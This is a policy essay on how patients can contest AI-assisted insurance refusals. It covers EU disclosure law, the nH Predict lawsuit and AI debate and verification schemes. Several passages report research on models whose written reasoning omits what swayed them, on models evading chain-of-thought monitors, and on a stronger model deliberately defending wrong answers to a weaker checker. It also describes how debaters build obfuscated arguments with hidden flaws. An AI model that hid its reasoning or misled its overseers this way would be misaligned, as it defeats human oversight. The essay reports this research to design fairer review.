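Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an insurer could send this text to the patient. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether such text accurately records how a model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

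Other tests give much lower rates of unfaithful reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then swapped the two and asked again. A model sometimes answered yes both times, with a plausible argument for each. They found this in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These rates are compatible with the higher ones from tests that use hints, because a model can compare sizes consistently and still fail to mention a hint that influenced its answer.

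Task difficulty also matters. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), found that when models need written steps to solve a problem, they have trouble hiding what they are doing. A model may not need written steps to refuse a routine claim. All these measurements come from models that are now old, so an insurer would have to test its own model.

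A patient who challenges the model's written reasoning may miss what influenced the decision. Suppose the written reason for a refusal is that the patient can walk too far, but the model was influenced by a note that a daughter lives nearby. The patient could prove the distance wrong and be refused again. A better test is to change one fact at a time and run the model several times on each version, since its answers may vary by chance. If removing the note turns most refusals into approvals, the note mattered, even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

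The written reasons are still useful if the insurer must adopt them as its own justification. If the patient disproves them, the insurer must either overturn the refusal or give another reason, which the patient can answer. This does not reveal what happened inside the model, but a judge deciding whether the policy covers the therapy does not need to know that.

### What European law grants

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires some of these disclosures. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, which covers most of the inputs. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 regulates, it must also say so and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article expressly grants access to the model's error record.

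Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an insurer can say that a doctor made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which held that a credit score is itself such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

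The same court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not.

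That last suggestion is in effect a counterfactual explanation, with the limits already described. It would help a patient whose file gives the wrong distance, but only if the insurer reports the effect of changing the distance. It would do little to show that the rule itself was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may also entitle people to query the model and to learn how much the outputs of equally good models differ in their case, but the court has not gone that far.

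The court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the customer may see. The company cannot refuse access just by calling something secret, and national law cannot exclude trade secrets from access as a general rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so a doctor's signature would not remove the right. But it applies only to certain high-risk uses, such as setting health insurance prices and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, and may not cover a private insurer's refusal of a claim.

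The right under Article 86 was due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for some products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, people probably cannot make much use of it before December 2027.

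### What a court ordered in the nH Predict case

An American patient cannot rely on these rules and may have to sue to learn how a model was used. The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care they should need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, recounts the case of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The suit, filed in November 2023, accuses UnitedHealth of using the program to deny care. The company disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. (The "90% error rate" often quoted from the case is the complaint's figure for challenged denials that were reversed,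 not for all denials.)

The surviving claims allege that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also produce records from its internal AI Review Board, along with performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. It does not have to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind the program.

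The judge withheld that material because she was not persuaded it was relevant to the contract claims, not because it was secret. The plaintiffs will therefore learn a lot about who made the decisions but less about whether the program was right about any particular patient. A court fits disclosure to the legal claim, and the outcome of this claim depends little on whether nH Predict was accurate.

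The staff records may reveal more than the code would have. According to Potter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the program projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, staff were in practice expected to follow the program, and an explanation of its calculations would not have shown a patient this.

Disclosure also came far too late to help Lokken. The order arrived almost four years after his injury, and the two sides were still fighting over other documents in August 2026. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) accuses UnitedHealth of refusing to respond to some requests unless the plaintiffs accepted a new defence. That is one party's account, but even a fully cooperative lawsuit would be too slow for someone who needs therapy this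 month. A review scheme should send the patient's inputs, the rule and the reasons with the refusal.

### The deployer's case for withholding

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. If an insurer published its model's code, competitors could copy the model, and the insurer would lose part of what it spent on development. But competitors would have little use for a patient's own file, the coverage rule or the reasons for one refusal. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy from opacity caused by complexity. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, but most patients would be no better informed because they could not understand it.

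When a dispute does depend on secret material, the judge can examine it privately, as the European court requires. Confidentiality agreements need limits too. One of Jin and Salehi's interviewees described one that, read strictly, would have barred an expert from telling a court about a software fault without the company's permission.

A deployer can also avoid disclosure by conceding the case. Several defence lawyers said that prosecutors or software companies withdrew evidence once a judge had allowed the defence to examine it closely. The client benefited, but the lawyers learned nothing they could use for the next client. An insurer might approve a persistent patient's therapy to keep its error record private. To prevent this, a scheme could require the insurer to give the review office the relevant records even after it concedes.

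Privacy is a stronger reason to limit questions to the model than to withhold patients' own files from them. Huang and Grote warn that someone who can query a model freely may be able to reconstruct it or infer sensitive information. Error records carry a smaller risk. If only three refused patients had a rare condition, a breakdown by condition could identify them, so the insurer should combine very small groups before publishing.

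The remaining worry is that people could game the system, using what they learn to get a result they should not have. A patient with free access to the model could find, in at most four tries, the score on a ten-point pain scale that turns a refusal into an approval. Huang and Grote note that privileged people are often better able to do this, so openness could increase inequality. The danger is greatest for facts that nobody can check. A patient gains little from knowing the 100-metre limit if a therapist measures the distance.

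A simple precaution is to make patients state the correct fact, and give any evidence for it, before they learn how the model responds. They could then test whether an error affected the decision without being able to try different facts to find a profitable one. Future patients could still learn the rule and change their accounts to fit it, but secrecy is a poor remedy when the rule is a term of the policy they paid for. The insurer has a better case for hiding a fraud check, such as one that flags clinics with unusual bills, because publishing the exact trigger would help dishonest clinics avoid it. If a fraud check stops a claim, the patient should learn that this was the reason, but only the judge should see the trigger.

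## Making up for the challenger's lack of expertise

A patient who receives the file, the coverage rule and the reasons for a refusal may still be unable to tell whether the medical reasoning is sound. The insurer has doctors, lawyers and a model that can write ten pages of argument in seconds. Critics of adversarial litigation have long complained about this kind of imbalance. Michael and colleagues list several of their objections, including that a skilful advocate can win by tricks, and that American prosecutors have more money than the defence and easier access to forensic laboratories and crime scenes.

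They reply that AI debate can remove the imbalance, because one model can argue both sides. A long exchange between two copies is also far cheaper than a long trial. They add that a neutral AI investigator would not avoid the problem, because it would still need an incentive to seek the truth, which is what debate is meant to create.

This reply fails when one side is an unaided person, because the imbalance returns and is probably larger than the gap between two lawyers. The imbalance also changes what the judge can infer. In the original design, an opponent's failure to refute a claim is good evidence that the claim is true. Michael and colleagues point out that this inference depends on the debaters being skilled, and that without skilled debaters, judges may have to demand positive proof from whoever makes the claim.

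Suppose a claim is as likely to be false as true, and nobody ever refutes a true one. If a strong opponent would refute a false claim 90% of the time, silence lowers the chance that the claim is false to 9%. If a patient challenging an insurer's model would refute it only 10% of the time, silence leaves that chance at 47%. A judge who treats the patient's silence like a strong opponent's will believe nearly every claim the insurer's model makes.

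### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even an equally strong opponent can lose to a bad argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which had many steps, only a few of them wrong. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which steps were.

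Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick mathematical test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number, and much of the world's encryption assumes that nobody can do this for numbers of that size. (Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest argument is so much easier to check.)

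They also give a general recipe. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports their answer, and repeats this with new claims. If the answer is wrong and the debater uses ten such claims, each with an independent even chance of being true, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at least one is false, though the opponent still has to work out which.

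Suppose the insurer's model defends a refusal with 20 steps that must all be right, and one of them is wrong. A challenger who can check three steps and has no idea where to look finds the flaw 15% of the time. The judge also learns little when the three checks find nothing. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have a single flaw, the chance of a flaw falls only from 50% to 46%.

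A more robust argument is easier to test. If the conclusion could fail only when five of the 20 steps were wrong, checking three steps at random would expose an error 60% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may let us trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to survive several.

Judges cannot reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano began to write out two honest arguments, each reached about 30 steps before it was half complete. Experts can also be right to be 90% confident without being able to explain why in steps a layperson can check, since some of their confidence comes from experience. This may be true of both the insurer's doctor and the patient's.

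Obfuscation may be less of a problem in a dispute about records. Michael and colleagues did not find it to be a significant difficulty in their debates, where debaters could quote the story and judges could ask questions. An insurance dispute also has evidence to quote, such as a dated walking test, although there is less of it for a prediction about recovery.

The patient may also not understand a step that a rehabilitation doctor could refute at once, so an ordinary technical argument can defeat the patient just as an obfuscated one would. An expert helper can solve that problem, but cannot help with a flaw that experts cannot find either. However, the patient knows some of the steps at first hand. If four of the 20 concern life at home, the patient can test those immediately. Together with three other checks, this gives a 35% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 15% from three checks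 alone.

### Winning without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. A prover model breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator model assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and indicates whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim until they reach something a human can judge. The prover scores more when the estimator's error is larger, and loses if it gets the direction wrong.

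In the 20-step example, the estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, which amounts to saying that the whole argument fails. A prover who does not know where the flaw is will probably pick a sound step, where the estimator's figure is off by only five percentage points, so the prover will earn very little. If the prover splits that step into 20 more and hides the flaw again, the error shrinks to a quarter of a point. The opponent therefore wins when neither side can locate the flaw, whereas in the older version of debate the opponent had to choose which step to attack and usually lost.

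Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest prover can win against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. The honest prover must know the answer to every smaller claim and must be able to find a *stable* argument. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem.

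In one example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies is enough to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 20 steps that must all hold, ρ is 20, because a 5% chance of error in each step can be enough to break the conclusion every time. The theorem guarantees the honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With two levels, that is 1/64 when ρ is 4 but only 1/8,000 when ρ is 20.

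The number of claims the prover offers at each level, *q*, also matters because the theoretical limit on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*). This factor is 64 for two claims and more than 10^18 for 20, so the prover would have to divide a long argument into only a few parts at a time.

A correct argument loses if it is not stable. If the insurer's model were the prover, some of the 800 correct refusals would be overturned because their justification depended on a delicate chain of reasoning. If the patient's side were the prover, some patients with good cases would lose for the same reason. Choosing who plays the prover therefore has much the same effect as assigning the burden of proof.

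An argument can also seem stable when it is not. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a writer who does not work on debate, examines this problem, which the protocol's designers had already flagged. One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, but the protocol cannot verify that the pieces are independent. For example, a patient's file may contain three notes that the patient walks well, all copied from one walking test.

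No patient could play the estimator unaided, since the proof requires the estimator to use at least as much computing as the prover, but a patient or judge can use the same idea. If each of the 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are right. Someone who cannot find the flaw can still object that the insurer has not justified its conclusion and ask for evidence that does not depend on all 20 steps.

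It is also unclear whether models can learn these roles. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to act as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In one published transcript, the prover's smaller claims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. This is hard to establish from shallow debates between models of at most eight billion parameters, and they do not regard the result as refuting the theory. They did not test obfuscated arguments.

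### How many checks a person would need

A patient could instead question the insurer's model directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, analyses when such questioning justifies accepting a model's claim. An interactive proof is a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may lie. In the paper, the verifier is a person with limited time who sometimes makes mistakes.

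The person first lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold. In each round, they pick an item at random, ask the model for the supporting details and compare them with fixed records. They reject the claim at the first failed check and accept it once enough checks have passed. Writing the list in advance stops the model from steering the person towards the sound parts of its argument.

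Two error rates determine how much a pass is worth. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that they do carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake, so its chance of passing one check is at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

A false claim's chance of passing several checks is at most the product of these limits. If one step in 20 is wrong, a random check misses it 95% of the time, so *q* is 0.95. If the person performs 90% of checks correctly, the limit for each check is 1 − 0.9 × 0.05, or 95.5%. A false claim could then survive three checks up to 87% of the time. It would have to pass 66 checks to bring the limit below 5%. In the paper's example, a conference schedule with 100 requirements would have to pass 332.

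These numbers are so high partly because random draws often repeat items. Checking each of the 20 steps once would be quicker. But each extra check gives the person another chance to find a fault that isn't there. Even if the model answers every question perfectly, a person with *c* = 0.9 is guaranteed only a 12% chance of completing 20 checks without a mistake, and only a 0.1% chance of completing 66. Some mistakes would be harmless, so a correct refusal might survive more often than that. Still, someone else should repeat any failed check, and the failure alone should not overturn the refusal.

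Stronger checks help much more than additional weak ones. The paper compares two ways of checking whether a model has correctly multiplied two large tables of numbers. A person could redo the whole multiplication or run a quick randomised test that exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. For the same total effort, the full recalculation misses a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time, because the person may make a mistake. Five quick tests miss one at most 3.3% of the time and still pass a correct answer at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on human error rates that the paper assumed and did not measure.

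A strong check for the patient would settle many steps at once. For example, a new walking test could undermine every part of the argument that depends on the old distance. The patient can also follow up anything that looks suspicious, but the formal guarantee is based only on the random checks, because nobody can say in advance how good a person's suspicions are.

The study used simulations in which one model questioned another, with no human participants. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, the smaller Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was told that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. On the harder questions of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet was not trying to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones. Haiku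 did not follow the paper's checking rules, so these results do not test the theorem. They suggest, however, that questioning a model achieves little when the questioner cannot evaluate the replies.

### What an AI critic adds

The patient could use their own model to evaluate the replies. Elasky and colleagues measured how much such a critic helps a weaker judge. A strong model answered programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its answer. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

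The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The critic raised this score by 14 points for a pair of Qwen models on programming (7 with a simpler prompt). On the puzzles, it raised the score by 14 points for a pair of Gemini models and 16 for a pair of Claude Opus models. It made no significant difference in two other pairings. Where it helped, it cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

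Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who had seen only the answer, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In one failed pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. When there was a critic, the judge summarised the disagreement instead of investigating it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, all judged by models.

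An insurer's reviewer may be a doctor with more medical expertise than the patient's chatbot, in which case the first condition seems to fail. But better information can also give an advocate an advantage. If the patient tells the advocate that the recorded distance was measured with a walking frame, even a modest model will have important information that the reviewer lacks. The advocate should therefore begin by interviewing the patient, then present what it learns in a form the reviewer can check, such as a request to repeat the test without the frame.

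A critic that is free to agree also gives the judge information by choosing a side. This may account for much of the benefit in the successful pairings, where judges ended up about as accurate as the critics. An advocate that always says the refusal is wrong can help only through its specific reasons. The model could provide both benefits by assessing the case privately before it argues. If it would fault 70% of 200 wrong refusals and 10% of 800 correct ones, it would encourage challenges from 140 patients with good cases and 80 with bad ones. Almost two-thirds of the encouraged patients would have good cases, compared with one-fifth of all refused patients.

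Most of the benefit in the experiment came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only the opening statements did as well as those who also read the rebuttals, and reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings. This suggests that a scheme should focus on one clear, checkable objection rather than a long exchange. However, both sides in the experiment had the same material from the start. An insurer may answer a challenge with a record the patient has never seen, so the patient should have at least one chance to reply to new evidence.

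### Appeals that patients already write with AI

Patients are already using AI to make up for their lack of expertise, without any formal scheme. Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, tells TIME readers that they can use AI to fight insurers that use it to deny care. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Uncover Hidden Medical Bill Discounts for Patients* (2026) reports that American patients increasingly use tools such as ChatGPT to look for errors in their hospital bills. Experts quoted in that article warn that the tools can misclassify charges and expose private information. An appeal that cites the wrong coverage rule may use up a patient's best chance of overturning a denial, whereas a misread billing code is relatively easy to correct.

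This popularity does not show that appeals written with AI succeed more often. Comparing the success rates of patients who did and did not use AI would be misleading, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. People who use AI may be younger, better at finding records or more confident that they are right. A review office could get a clearer answer by offering an AI drafting tool to a random half of patients and comparing the two halves' success rates, counting patients who ignored the offer.

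The office would also need to know which refusals were wrong. Suppose that each half contains 100 patients with good cases and 400 with bad ones, that everyone appeals, and that the tool raises the success rate from 40% to 60% in both groups. It would win care for 20 more patients who should have it and 80 more who should not. A tool that gave the same help only to patients with good cases would be much better, even though it would raise the overall success rate by only four percentage points instead of 20. Making appeals more fluent might help both groups, while helping patients find a missing record should mostly help those with good cases.

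### Who should supply the advocate

An AI advocate could come from the insurer, the patient or an independent body such as a review office or legal aid service. No experiment appears to have compared these sources, so the choice depends mainly on who pays, whom the advocate serves and which errors it is likely to miss.

| Supplier | Cost | Loyalty | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Low, since it already has the model and the file | The insurer controls the patient's advocate | The same as those of the refusing model, if it uses a copy |
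| Patient | Falls on the patient, in money, time and privacy | To the patient, but it may tell them what they want to hear | Unknown, and hard for the patient to test |
| Independent body | Someone has to fund it | To the patient, if the funder cannot reward refusals | The body can look for a model with different ones |

Using the insurer's own model as the patient's advocate would be better than nothing, and it is the closest match to the equal debaters that Michael and colleagues had in mind. The models that Elasky and colleagues tested were better at checking answers than at producing them, and a copy of the answering model was often a useful critic. But the insurer could weaken the advocate by changing its instructions, and no patient would notice. The insurer might also read the patient's conversations with the advocate and learn about weaknesses in the case before the hearing.

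A patient who brings their own model avoids that conflict, but the quality of help would then depend on which model each patient can afford and how well they can use it. Critics of litigation object to the same inequality between advocates. A stroke patient who has trouble reading or typing would be at a particular disadvantage. Chatbots also tend to reinforce what their users already believe, so a patient with a hopeless case may hear that it is strong.

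When a model acts as a patient's advocate, its blind spots matter more than its overall accuracy. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 1,000 refusals are wrong. A copy of the insurer's model judges 90% of the refusals correctly, but its 100 errors are all wrong refusals that it fails to recognise, so it would support only 100 of the 200 patients with good cases. A different model that is right 85% of the time on both wrong and correct refusals would support 170 of those patients, although it would also fault 120 correct refusals. The second model makes more errors overall but is the better advocate, provided the judge checks its objections. Using a different company's model does not guarantee different blind spots, since leading models often make the same mistakes. An independent body could measure the overlap by testing candidate advocates on refusals that careful human reviews had already found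 to be wrong.

That makes an independent body the best default, if someone pays for it. Suppose an AI advocate and a short conversation with a trained helper cost $30 per patient. Covering all 1,000 refused patients would cost $30,000, the price of one and a half courses of therapy at $20,000 each. Insurers could pay a fixed fee for every refusal, so that the advocate's income would not depend on who wins.

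A body independent of the insurer should give the patient an advocate who argues for them, and leave neutrality to the judge. The 1973 experiment with law students suggested that a neutral helper is at a disadvantage against a partisan. The body could let patients choose among several tested models, since participants in mock trials were more satisfied when they could choose their own attorney. Patients who prefer their own chatbot could still use it to draft a challenge, which the independent advocate would check for invented facts and wrong coverage rules before the judge sees it.

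## Setting the costs and rewards of a challenge

Even an excellent advocate helps only the patients who decide to challenge. Someone weighing up that decision will challenge a refusal when

*pB* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of winning as they see it, *B* is what winning is worth to them, and *c* is the cost of challenging, including time and worry as well as money.

Suppose a course of therapy is worth $20,000 to a patient, and reviewers overturn 90% of the wrong refusals they see and 10% of the correct ones. A wrongly refused patient who knew these odds would expect to gain $18,000 by challenging, enough to justify weeks of phone calls. But one who thinks insurers almost never change their minds, and puts the chance of success at 1%, would expect to gain only $200 and might give up. A correctly refused patient could expect to gain $2,000, because reviewers make mistakes. Under the same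 scheme, wronged patients may therefore stay silent while others challenge without good grounds.

The condition also leaves out the effects on other people. A challenge may expose a fault that affects 50 other patients, but a self-interested challenger has no reason to count their gains. Someone with a hopeless case also doesn't pay for the reviewer's time. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $60 blood test and an appeal takes $100 worth of effort, nobody acting in their own interest will appeal, even if they are certain to win and however many people the insurer treats this way.

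### What an overturn rate reveals

Suppose 30% of the 200 wrongly refused patients and 10% of the 800 correctly refused ones challenge. The insurer receives 140 challenges, 60 with good grounds and 80 without. Its reviewers overturn 54 of the wrong refusals and 8 of the correct ones, 62 in all, or 44% of the challenges. The other 146 wrong refusals stand, 6 because the reviewers mistakenly upheld them and 140 because nobody challenged them.

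Of the refusals, 20% are wrong, and appeals correct only 27% of those. The insurer might still cite the 44% success rate as evidence that its appeals work, and a critic might cite it as evidence that nearly half the refusals are wrong. Someone who knew exactly how accurate the reviewers were could work out that about 60 of the 140 challengers had good grounds, but could not tell how many of the 860 patients who did not appeal also had good grounds. The total number of wrong refusals could therefore be anywhere from about 60, if none of them did, to about 920, if all of them did.

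The overturn rate can also rise as the scheme gets worse. The table compares the basic example with two others. In one, a long form deters most patients, so only 10% of the wrongly refused and 1% of the rest challenge. In the other, easy access and free help lead 90% of the wrongly refused and 50% of the rest to challenge.

| | Long form | Basic example | Easy access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 28 | 140 | 580 |
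| Overturn rate | 67% | 44% | 35% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 182 | 146 | 38 |
| Correct refusals overturned | About 1 | 8 | 40 |

Rewarding insurers for a low overturn rate would encourage them to make challenges easy here, but it would equally encourage them to use reviewers who always agree with the model. The rate is more informative when read with the share of refusals that people challenge and the reason for each reversal.

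### How many people appeal insurance refusals

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026, draws on a survey of 4,589 working-age Americans with private insurance. One in five reported that in the previous year their insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member. Only about half of them appealed. Among those who challenged a refusal made before treatment, 30% got the care approved, a quarter got approval for a different kind of care, and a third received another refusal.

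Insurers themselves report far fewer appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, including its private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that individuals buy through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace.

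| Refusals | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, before treatment, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Marketplace plans, bills after treatment, 2024 | About 0.3% | 34% |

The survey and the counts measure different things. People probably remember the refusals that mattered to them, and some may consider a call to the insurer an appeal. The marketplace figure includes every unpaid bill from a doctor or hospital in the plan's network, and a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as duplicate or incomplete claims. The counts also combine refusals by software and by people, so they show how often people challenge refusals in general.

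The 80.7% in the first row covers only refusals that were appealed, and it can't be applied to all Medicare Advantage refusals because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. KFF also points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. In that case, the refusal may have been justified by the file the insurer had, even though the patient qualified for coverage. Still, about 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. If only one in ten of those was wrong, about 360,000 wrong refusals were left in place, almost as many as the roughly 380,000 refusals that insurers overturned.

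KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures. In 2025, the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in private plans for Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes) and 43% in the marketplace. The 67% covers only non-urgent requests to six insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment, so it does not show a fall from 80.7%. Insurers had to publish percentages but not counts, so one that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

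### Who stays silent

Patients who appeal less often do not necessarily have weaker cases. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport but only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and supplies, a category that includes powered wheelchairs and artificial legs. Yet 63.9% of the equipment appeals succeeded, compared with 26.3% of the ambulance appeals. This may be because only people with unusually strong equipment claims appealed, but we would also expect this pattern if many people with good claims gave up.

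Low expectations are one reason people give up. Many people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who did not appeal thought appealing would make no difference. Others doubted that they had the right to appeal or did not know whom to contact. In a focus group, one man said he had reluctantly paid for laboratory tests himself because he was busy and worried about his credit record.

Awareness of the right to an outside review varies by type of insurance. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 58% of people with Medicare knew about it, compared with 45% of those with Medicaid and 34% of those with marketplace plans. How often people appeal also seems to depend on the insurer. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, the share of refusals appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

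Insurers report totals without saying who appealed, so these counts cannot show whether poorer or sicker patients appeal less. They may, because a stroke patient who struggles to speak finds each phone call harder, and someone paid by the hour may lose wages while on the phone. But a patient who cannot afford private therapy has more to gain from winning.

### Complaints against online platforms

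People challenge automated decisions on a much larger scale under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act lets users complain to an online platform about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

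Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Where platforms reported outcomes, they had decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of them. The reversal rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at SHEIN, an online retailer. These differences may result more from how platforms record complaints than from how accurate their original decisions were. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) implies a rate of 56% for YouTube in the first half of 2025, excluding advertisements.

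*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight platforms with a public database of their moderation decisions and finds substantial inconsistencies for all eight. For example, almost all of X's database entries concern artificially generated media. According to these entries, X handled practically every case without automation on the day the content was posted, which is implausible. Trujillo and colleagues advise caution in comparing platforms.

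A user who loses a complaint can take it to an outside body, but few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the outside disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Users can win by default, so this figure does not measure how often platforms were wrong on the merits.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these outside bodies, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, it ruled for the user without reviewing the disputed content because the platform had not supplied it. When the centre did review the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. Including the defaults would raise the figure to 88%. In account suspensions, where platforms usually sent nothing, the centre overturned only 35% of the few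 decisions it could review.

Winning may not get the account back either. The European Commission explains that outside bodies' decisions are not binding, although platforms must engage with the process in good faith. In the first half of 2025, Google lost 65 of these disputes outright and reported implementing none of the adverse verdicts. If the deployer ignores the verdict, *B* in the condition for challenging is close to zero, and even a free challenge is hardly worth the effort. An insurer's scheme should therefore make the reviewer's verdict binding on the insurer.

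### How repeat players use settlement

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why organisations tend to do better than individuals in court even when judges are neutral. He distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers, which fight many similar cases, from "one-shotters", such as a patient with a single claim. Repeat players know the procedure, employ specialists and build relationships with officials. They can risk losing a case because they have many others, while a patient may have everything at stake in one.

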